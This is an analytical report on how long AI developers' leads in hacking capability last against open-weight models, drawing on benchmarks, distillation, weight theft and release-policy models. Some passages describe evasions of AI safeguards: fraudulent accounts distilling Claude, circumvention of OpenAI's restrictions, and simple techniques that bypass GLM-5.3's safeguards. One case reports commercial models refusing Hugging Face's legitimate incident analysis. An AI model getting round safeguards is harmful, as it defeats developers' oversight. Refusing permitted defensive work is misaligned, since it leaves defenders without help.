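| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

It is unclear from the table whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that open models were catching up at hacking, while Epoch and the 17-benchmark comparison found that they were falling slightly further behind in general. All three findings could be right, since they cover different skills. AISI's July result is also based on only two open models, the better of which was a month old.

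### Converting index points into months

Epoch's figures for May 2026, 4 months and 8 points, look inconsistent at first. The best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gap of 8 points takes

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

to close. Epoch's 90% interval of 7 to 11 points becomes 6 to 9 months. Epoch itself compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

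Most of the difference comes from Epoch's generous rule for deciding that an open model has caught up. Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark scores, to see how uncertain the ranking is. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which requires the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag is 6 months.

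The other reason is that closed models improve in steps, while the conversion assumes a steady rise. Moonshot AI released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with an index score of 151.6. That falls between the scores of GPT-5 (150.0, released on 7 August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November 2025). Counting from GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.6 was more than eight months behind. But Epoch counts from the last day on which no closed model was better, so when a model scores between two successive closed models, its lag excludes the time between their releases. For Kimi K2.6, that day was 17 November 2025 at the latest under the strict rule, which puts it at least five months behind.

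Both methods are valid. The 4-month figure is the time until an open model is plausibly as good, and the 6- or 7-month figures are closer to the time until it probably is. A developer should use the shorter time when planning how long defenders have before outsiders might match its model, and should have to use the same figure when it boasts of its lead.

### Why the estimates differ

Some developers train their models to do well on public benchmarks, or use training data that includes the questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about 2 months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report and about 8 months behind on CAISI's, some of which are private. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not have chosen them because the model did badly on them.

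GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern in programming. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of repairs to real software, CAISI found 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 87.1% for Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. The larger gap on PortBench doesn't prove that Z.ai trained for the public test, because the two tests also require different skills. All these models scored above 94% on public mathematics contests, which left no gap to measure.

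Private tests can make open models look worse than they are. To keep their questions secret, some testers run the models through outside hosting companies, whose software may have faults that lower the scores. This probably does not explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled and checked its setup by reproducing the developers' own scores on a public science test.

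How long a lead lasts also depends on the length of the tasks. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were 4 months older. On the 32-step attack on the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then got stuck. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model.

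One explanation is that small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed. A model that completes each step 98% of the time would finish the attack in 52% of attempts (0.98³²), while one that completes each step 95% of the time would finish in only 19%. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Real agents can go back and retry steps, so the actual effect is smaller, but in the same direction.

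Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, supports this explanation in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It attributes the remaining gap less to basic knowledge of hacking than to the ability to keep a long operation on course and recover from setbacks. AISI is less sure, because it cannot tell from the point where a model gets stuck whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or had lost track of the operation.

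Most of these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro compares publicly released models, and Epoch's index includes only models with enough public scores. If a developer uses a model internally for six weeks before announcing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, a lag of four months from the announcement is about five and a half months from the start of internal use. If a developer never releases its best model, the lag behind that model may not appear in the data.

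AISI also expects an error in the other direction, with its tests slightly underestimating what the open models can do. It did not tune its software for these models or try special methods to get more out of them. An attacker with a particular target would have strong reason to make that effort.

### GLM-5.3 against Mythos 5

GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index in October 2026. Z.ai announced it on 14 August, about two months after GLM-5.2, and held back the weights for two weeks. It had caught up with Mythos 5 in some rows of the earlier table but not in others.

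GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. The difference is about 10 of the 1,507 tasks, which is well within chance. The test is also close to saturated, and an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 83.3%, so similar scores on it are weak evidence that two models are equally good.

The gap was much larger when the model had to build an exploit. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed about half as many exploits as Mythos 5 on ExploitGym in six hours. The ExploitGym comparison is approximate because Z.ai adjusted the time limits for how fast each model runs, but no plausible adjustment would account for a twofold difference.

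Even so, GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. The two share a base model, so the whole gain came from post-training. Z.ai describes the hacking ability as emergent and says it developed faster than the company expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise on hacking tasks. Such practice can raise a model's scores on similar tests more than its ability in real work.

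At least some of the ability carried over to real software. In October, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A model that is months behind on an index can therefore already be good enough for a serious attack, even though Mythos 5 would probably have been faster or more reliable.

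An open model that is good enough for a task may also be cheaper. By AISI's estimate, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 $15.17. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more. But at the advertised prices, outsiders who use an open model for tasks like these pay no more than a closed model's customers, so the price of running the model would not keep the capability exclusive.

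### Why a past lag does not predict when a jump will be matched

AISI warned that its figure of 4 to 7 months does not predict when open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Every lag in the table is for a capability level that open models had already reached. The averages therefore leave out gaps that are still open, which are likely to include the levels that are hardest to match.

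A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that closed models improve along a steady trend and open models follow the same trend *L* months later. Then a closed model appears that is *J* months ahead of the trend. If open models continue at their old pace, they will match it after

*L* + *J* months

AISI estimates *L* at 4 months, and Epoch estimates that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of trend (*J*). Together, these estimates imply that open models would match it 11 months after its April 2026 announcement, in March 2027. Epoch's interval for *J* is 3 to 13 months, which gives a total of 7 to 17 months. Someone who added only *L* to the announcement date would have expected a match in August 2026.

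In August, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on one test, ExploitBench, about three points below the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's scoring was slightly more lenient than CAISI's, since it credited a model with every milestone it reached across three rounds of testing. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai reported 24.4% and CAISI 21.4%. Allowing for that difference, GLM-5.3 was somewhat behind Mythos Preview, but much closer than the calculation would suggest, because open models had also improved sharply through better post-training.

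GLM-5.3 is further behind on Epoch's broader hacking index, with a lag of 6 to 7 months. Since it launched in August, that puts it level with the best closed models of January or February, before the announcement of Mythos Preview. So by autumn 2026, open models had nearly matched the jump on one important test but had probably not matched it overall.

How long a lead lasts also depends on how reliably a model has to succeed. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench. Closed models first solved some of its attacks in early 2026, and the open model Kimi K3 did so by the summer. Measured by first success, open models were about three months behind. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack once in 10 attempts, about that long after an early version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. But on average Kimi K3 got only to step 17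 of the attack's 32, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not reach the last milestone, running arbitrary code, in any of the 41 tasks. The leading closed models reached it in 20 tasks on average, so their lead on that measure had not yet ended.

An attacker with many targets could already use an open model that succeeds once in ten attempts, but an attacker who has to break into a particular company unnoticed would have to wait longer for one that is reliable enough.

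### From open weights to consumer hardware

Even when a model's weights are free, running it takes hardware, and the largest models need a lot. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each. A high-end graphics card for home computers has around 32 gigabytes of memory. CAISI ran the similar GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips. Users without such hardware have to pay a hosting company, which can see that they are running the model and may have rules about how they use it.

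Models that people can run on their own computers catch up later. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best AI models within a year. That year starts when the closed model is released, so it includes the time an open model of any size takes to catch up. If that takes 6 months, a model that fits on a home computer takes up to 6 months more.

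Epoch's estimate covers general performance and predates the April 2026 jump in hacking ability. Small models may take longer to match Mythos Preview at long attacks, where even large open models have fallen behind. AISLE's tests showed that in April 2026 small models were already good enough for work that needs only short steps, such as recognising a flaw in a function someone has already picked out.

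## How a lead ends, and what can prolong it

A developer can try to prolong its lead by stopping others from stealing its model or copying its answers, but this can work only until a rival independently trains an equally good model. OpenAI, the first company to match Anthropic's Mythos models at building exploits, appears to have done this.

### Independent development

Leading developers train similar networks on similar data with similar chips, so they tend to develop the same capabilities. An announcement also helps rivals, because they learn from it that a result is possible and worth paying for. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which a second runner managed soon after the first.

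The best-documented case is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other developers had reasoning models within months of its release in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Academic researchers can sometimes catch up too. A small team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

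In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which a leading company turns new research into a much better model, and the others then work out what it did and close the gap. By their count, open models have caught up about twice as fast in each new cycle as in the one before, but the count covers only three cycles and uses benchmarks the researchers chose themselves. They also admit they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although the open-weight Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

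Independent development is slow even when the method is known. A rival that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would still need a new training run, which Epoch AI estimates would take perhaps three months. It would usually need to run experiments too. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), two Chinese developers that trail the American leaders, use much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still need to experiment despite other companies' discoveries.

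### Falling costs

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper over time because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more organisations can afford to reach any given standard. The performance effect is that every organisation gets a better model for the same money. The richest developer can use that gain to reach new capabilities first, so it may stay ahead for years even as every capability it pioneers spreads to others.

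An invented example shows both effects. Suppose the cost of reaching any standard falls by a factor of four each year. A tenfold fall then takes log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.66 years, or about 20 months. The table shows what three budgets buy, as multiples of what $1 million buys today.

| Training budget | Today | After 20 months | After 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
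| $100 million | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| $10 million | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The organisation with $100 million reaches the leader's present level after 20 months, and the one with $10 million after 40. By then the leader has advanced too, and is still ten times ahead of the second organisation and a hundred times ahead of the third.

The value of that remaining lead depends on the task. If a model can already find every serious flaw in a small program, a better model adds nothing, and all that matters is how widely the older capability has spread. If the model has to get past defenders who also use AI, being ten times ahead may still decide the outcome.

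A poorer developer can't rely on falling costs to match the leader's newest model. It needs another way to make up the difference in spending. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI.

### Leaked methods and staff who move

Some of a frontier developer's knowledge is simple enough for an employee to explain in an afternoon. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. Many universities could test ideas on that scale. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people do work relevant to frontier AI, which makes secrets hard to keep.

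Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the best-known example of this route, in 2021. They took a great deal of knowledge with them, but the company still needed about two years and large sums of outside money before it released its first public Claude model.

Practitioners report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and several of the most important methods pay off only at large scale. Someone who has heard about such a method but has no large cluster of chips can't confirm that it works or benefit much from it.

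Leaks also help the leaders. Rich companies read what open developers publish and can outbid those developers for staff. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for the cost of living. Researchers leave large companies for small ones, but many also go the other way. Leaks probably do more to keep the leading companies close to one another than to help developers with a tenth of their computing power.

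### Distillation

A developer can distil a competitor's model by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work or write practice tasks for it. Companies routinely and legitimately distil their own models into small versions that cost less to run, but a competitor can use the same method without permission to end another developer's lead.

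Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) is the most detailed account of such copying. It accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it mainly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
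| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

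Anthropic bases the accusations on account data that outsiders can't inspect. It competes with all three companies and supports export controls on AI chips, which the post also argues for. But another American developer has also complained. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

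It is harder to establish how much the copying helped. Anthropic writes that rapid progress by these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Epoch AI, which is more cautious, estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, and notes that about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought that so much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

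Anthropic's account gives much better reason to think that distilling Claude shaped MiniMax's models than that it shaped DeepSeek's. If MiniMax's exchanges averaged about 7,700 tokens (100 billion tokens / 13 million exchanges) and DeepSeek's were as long, DeepSeek got a little over 1 billion tokens. Well-chosen questions can be worth more than their number suggests, though, and DeepSeek may have had other sources.

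Epoch AI also tried to estimate how much computing distillation saves. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into other open models, it reduced the pre-training computing needed several-fold on a test of science questions and by far more on a mathematics test. Broader evidence is scarcer. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of the method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. Epoch concludes, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computing several times smaller but does not close it.

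Anthropic and Epoch may disagree less than they seem to. In the invented example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget needs 20 months to reach the leader's present level. If distillation cuts the developer's costs by a factor of five, only a twofold gap remains. With costs falling fourfold a year, that gap closes in log 2 / log 4 = 0.5 years. Distillation therefore shortens the wait from 20 months to 6, even though it could not close the gap alone.

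A distilled model is usually weaker than its teacher, especially if it is small. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a school mathematics contest, while models distilled from it scored 72.6% with 32 billion weights and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind but worse on other tasks. To carry out long tasks, a model generally has to practise in simulated environments and learn from its mistakes, so the follower still has to build those environments and pay for the practice.

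A developer can hide some abilities from would-be copiers. For example, Claude Fable 5's safeguards limit how much its answers contain about hacking that a competitor could train on. This may not help much if hacking skill comes with general coding ability, as Anthropic believes, because Moonshot AI and MiniMax mainly collected coding data.

### Theft of weights and unauthorised use

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once, so theft could end a lead as abruptly as the leak of EternalBlue did. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, including bribing employees, breaking in physically and tampering with equipment before it arrives. It also defines five levels of security, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the one below. The lowest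 should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A company that can keep out criminals may therefore still be unable to stop a determined government from stealing its weights.

Their advice includes keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. The size of the file also helps the defender somewhat. If a developer limited all outgoing traffic from the computers that hold its weights to one gigabyte an hour, copying a file as large as GLM-5.3's over the network would take a month. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a copy on a disk.

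The clearest public case is the leak of Meta's first Llama model. Meta sent the weights to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them where anyone could download them. Llama was well short of the frontier, and Meta had already given the weights to many people, so we can infer little from the leak about how hard it would be to steal a closely guarded model. But it shows that one dishonest or careless recipient is enough to make a model's weights public.

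Stolen weights don't include the training code or the knowledge needed to build a successor, and the copy doesn't improve when the developer's model does. But the thief can distil the stolen model with no limit on the number of questions, and can use it for AI research. A theft may therefore speed up the thief's own development long after the stolen model is outdated.

People can also use a restricted model without getting its weights, and this seems to have happened with Mythos Preview. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an outside contractor, which helped the group get in. Members had been using the model regularly for two weeks, though reportedly not for hacking. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live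 demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, but did not confirm the access.

If the report is right, outsiders other than Anthropic's partners had access to the model on the first day. This did less damage than a theft of the weights would have, since Anthropic still held them and could shut off the access. But it could do that only after learning of the access, and a more careful group would not have demonstrated its access to a journalist.

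### How much time a developer gains by closing a route

A lead can end by several routes, and it ends when the first of them succeeds. A simple model shows how much closing one route would prolong the lead. It assigns each route a rate, the average number of times a year that route would succeed if nothing else changed. If the routes are independent and their rates are constant, the rates add up to a total *λ*. The expected length of the lead is then 1/*λ* years, and the chance that it lasts at least *t* years is e^(−*λt*).

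Suppose independent development would end a lead at a rate of 1 a year, distillation at 0.6 and theft at 0.4. These numbers are invented. The rates add up to 2 a year, so the expected lead is half a year. Independent development ends the lead in 50% of cases, distillation in 30% and theft in 20%.

| What the developer achieves | Total rate | Expected lead | Chance that it lasts six months |
|---|---|---|---|
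| Nothing | 2.0 | 6 months | 37% |
| Stops theft | 1.6 | 7.5 months | 45% |
| Stops distillation | 1.4 | 8.6 months | 50% |
| Stops both | 1.0 | 12 months | 61% |
| Stops both, and rivals' own work goes half as fast | 0.5 | 24 months | 78% |

Perfect protection against both kinds of copying doubles the expected lead, but only from 6 months to 12. Protection adds more time when rivals are slow to develop the capability independently. If independent development had a rate of 0.5 from the start, stopping both kinds of copying would extend the expected lead from 8 months to 24, a gain of 16 months instead of 6.

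A constant rate describes independent development poorly, because nobody can train a frontier model in the first week. Suppose instead that a rival is certain to finish its own model after exactly 12 months, while distillation and theft keep their combined rate of 1 a year. The expected lead is then 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. Stopping both kinds of copying extends it to 12 months, a gain of 4.4 months, which is somewhat less than in the table. In practice, distilling a rival's model also helps a developer build its own sooner, so stopping distillation would slow independent development too.

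It also matters who catches up. Under Hayden's test (can an adversary do this?), theft by a hostile state matters much more than OpenAI matching the capability, and the developer is less likely to learn of the theft. A defender-first window may stay open after a responsible competitor catches up, as long as the competitor also restricts its model.

### Scarce computing

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, which should slow Chinese developers' own work. Anthropic argues that the controls also limit distillation, because copying on a large scale takes advanced chips. Epoch AI considers computing power the largest factor in who can compete at the frontier. In April 2026 it thought the gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI had earlier suggested that the gap might be widening.

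Four months later, post-training alone made his company's GLM-5.3 much better at building exploits, which suggests that a shortage of chips need not prevent a large gain in one skill. Anthropic's February post does not list Z.ai among the companies that distilled Claude, but this is only weak evidence that Z.ai never did, since Anthropic named only the campaigns it had found.

Smugglers can also get chips into China, and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad or eventually make better chips at home. More fundamentally, export controls don't slow American competitors. OpenAI, which has plenty of computing power, was the first to catch up with Anthropic. Scarce computing power can delay a capability's arrival in open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, far more than its arrival at a second company.

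### Withholding the model

Distilling a model requires access to its outputs, so large-scale distillation becomes very difficult if a developer keeps its best model for its own staff or a few customers it knows well. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that distillation can begin within a day of an ordinary release.

For two months, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview, so a competitor had little chance to collect millions of its answers. OpenAI nonetheless caught up by late June, less than three weeks after the public release of Fable 5, which was hardly enough time to distil Fable, train a new frontier model on the results and test it. Withholding Mythos Preview probably made no difference to OpenAI, though it may have delayed developers that rely more on copying.

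Withholding its best model also reduces a developer's revenue, leaving it less to spend on the computing that helps keep it ahead. If it sold only a weaker model distilled from the best one, competitors could copy only the weaker model, and their copies would probably be weaker still.

### AI that speeds up its developer's research

A developer with the best model can use it to build the next one. In April 2026, Epoch AI said the gain from this was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. It may have changed sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

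METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw data on unreleased models. Much of the evidence they could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and adding other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

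Outsiders could not easily have seen the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. That interpretation is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

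METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR's figure leaves out the growth in computing for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy more computing to test their ideas. Counting that growth, he puts AI's share below half. He uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

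(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this formula, ten times as much research labour with the same computing makes progress only 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5 times as fast. The tenfold figure follows Cotra (2026), who estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to double overall progress, although her estimate is very uncertain. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

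Under the same formula, a rival with equally good researchers and AI models but a tenth of the research compute would make software progress at 0.1^0.45 ≈ 35% of the leader's pace. A rival with few chips therefore would not keep up for long, even with a stolen copy of the leader's best model.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress again, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. Cotra says they also include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed of progress to AI. Readers therefore can't check how much of the acceleration is due to AI or how long it is likely to last. The missing evidence might not settle these questions, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible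 interpretations. The published evidence also comes largely from tasks with clear answers, and progress may be slower on work that is harder to grade. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks rivals could copy some of what it does.

Faster research at one company doesn't prolong its hold on a capability it already has. Suppose that the leader is *G* months ahead, measured in months of progress at the old pace, and that a rival now works at *u* times that pace. The rival reaches the leader's present level after *G*/*u* months, whatever the leader does in the meantime. For a capability that the leader reaches *t* months from now, working at *v* times the old pace, the lag will be

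(*G* + *vt*)/*u* − *t*

months. The table takes *G* = 6 and looks at a capability that the leader reaches a year from now.

| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Lag for today's best capability | Lag for the capability reached in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 1 | 6 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 1.4 | 4.3 months | 9.4 months |
| 2 | 2 | 3 months | 3 months |

Future leads become much longer if only the leader speeds up, but shorter than before if everyone speeds up equally, because rivals then cover the same distance in half the time. METR assessed the pace of research only at Anthropic, so its assessment can't show which of these rows is most accurate.

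## Whom restriction delays, and what defenders do with a head start

A developer that withholds a model delays only the people who can't get something as good elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service might steal a model or have one trained, while a small hospital's IT department can only wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically and also gives the chance that a head start helps defenders. That chance depends on how quickly defenders turn access into protection, and Project Glasswing has produced some evidence of how quickly they do so.

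### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people outside the developer into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will work to get a substitute if they can't have the model. Opportunistic misusers won't go to that trouble but would misuse a model that was easy to get. Dispersed defenders are the many maintainers, companies and public bodies that look after software and networks.

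The developer has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and chooses one of four policies:

- controlled access, with no public release of the weights
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model at once and the public gets the weights after a time *τ*
- immediate release of the weights with safeguards
- immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions

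Sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from open weights, so in Commey's model these safeguards deter only opportunistic misusers. The safeguards also hinder some legitimate work. Commey scores each policy by its benefits minus its harms, discounting later years, and subtracts a one-off penalty for lasting losses because nobody can recall published weights.

Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders each wait for a substitute. Each wait is exponential, meaning the yearly rate *λ* at which it ends stays constant. This rate covers every route to a substitute, from theft to a competitor's release. The average wait is 1/*λ* years, as in the earlier calculation of how long a lead lasts.

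### Why faster adversaries are not enough to justify release

Let *ρ* be the rate at which Commey discounts the future. Someone who gets a substitute after *T* years and keeps it has e^(−*ρT*)/*ρ* discounted years of access, out of a maximum of 1/*ρ*. The average of e^(−*ρT*) over an exponential wait is *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*), so a group's expected access is

*A* = (1/*ρ*) × *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*)

This quantity rises with *λ*, the only part of it that differs between the groups. Restriction therefore gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey's illustrative values are 0.35 for *ρ* and, for *λ*, 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. With these values, adversaries get 73% of the access they would have had under immediate release, and defenders get 67%.

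It does not follow that the developer should release the model, because release gives all three groups full access and the decision depends on how much each would gain. The table uses the same rates to show the position one year after the decision. Opportunistic misusers make no effort to find a substitute, so the table simplifies their figure to zero.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one within a year | What immediate release adds |
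|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Dispersed defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic misusers | Very long | About 0% | About 100 percentage points |

Release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries here, but it helps opportunistic misusers most. Whether release is a good idea depends on how much harm those misusers would do, how much protection defenders would produce, and how bad the lasting losses might be. How useful the model is to each side also matters. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, yet release adds more to the adversaries' capability after a year, because the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders.

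If an adversary already has an equally good model, a developer that withholds its own model does not reduce that adversary's capability, but does deprive defenders of the model. Withholding can still be right, but only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh the protection defenders lose.

Restrictions have already hindered a defender. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own hardware. As Commey points out, nobody ran a controlled comparison, and Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. Hugging Face found a substitute quickly, but it hosts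 such models, and most victims would have had more trouble.

### The chance that a defender-first window works

A head start is useful only if the selected defenders have protection in place before adversaries have a substitute and before the public release. Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders finish, so that they take 1/*μ* years on average, and let *λ* now be the adversaries' rate. The probability density for defenders finishing at time *t* is *μ*e^(−*μt*), and the chance that adversaries still have nothing by then is e^(−*λt*). Multiplying the two and integrating from the start of the window to its end at *τ* gives

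chance of success = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if there were no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the deadline.

Commey's baseline for *μ* is 2.5, which means that defenders take 4.8 months on average. Suppose *λ* is 2, an average wait of six months, which is close to Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. With a window of half a year, the chance of success is

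2.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−2.25)) ≈ 0.50

Making the window longer would barely help. A year would raise the chance to 55%, and an unlimited window would raise it to only 56%, because after a year adversaries usually have their substitute. If defenders instead worked twice as fast within the original six months, the chance would be 69%.

The result also depends on how the waiting time is distributed. A constant rate of arrival fits theft better than a rival's training run. If the substitute arrives after exactly six months, the defenders' chance of success is 1 − e^(−1.25), or about 0.71. Two planners who agree that the lag averages six months can therefore differ by 21 percentage points on the chance that the head start will work.

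| Defenders' average time | Success if the substitute's arrival is random, averaging six months | Success if it arrives at exactly six months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 26% | 39% |
| 4.8 months | 50% | 71% |
| 2 months | 74% | 95% |
| 2 weeks | 93% | More than 99% |

Defenders who work slowly fail under either assumption, while those who work quickly fail mainly when a substitute appears earlier than expected. Once defenders are working quickly, a developer can therefore improve their chances by guarding its weights well.

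The actual lag after Claude Mythos Preview was somewhat shorter than six months. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic treat GLM-5.3 as the model that gives attackers comparable ability. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Z.ai had scheduled the release of the weights for 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. With *μ* at 2.5, defenders would have had a 62% chance of finishing by then. They had longer for the hardest attacks, where GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview.

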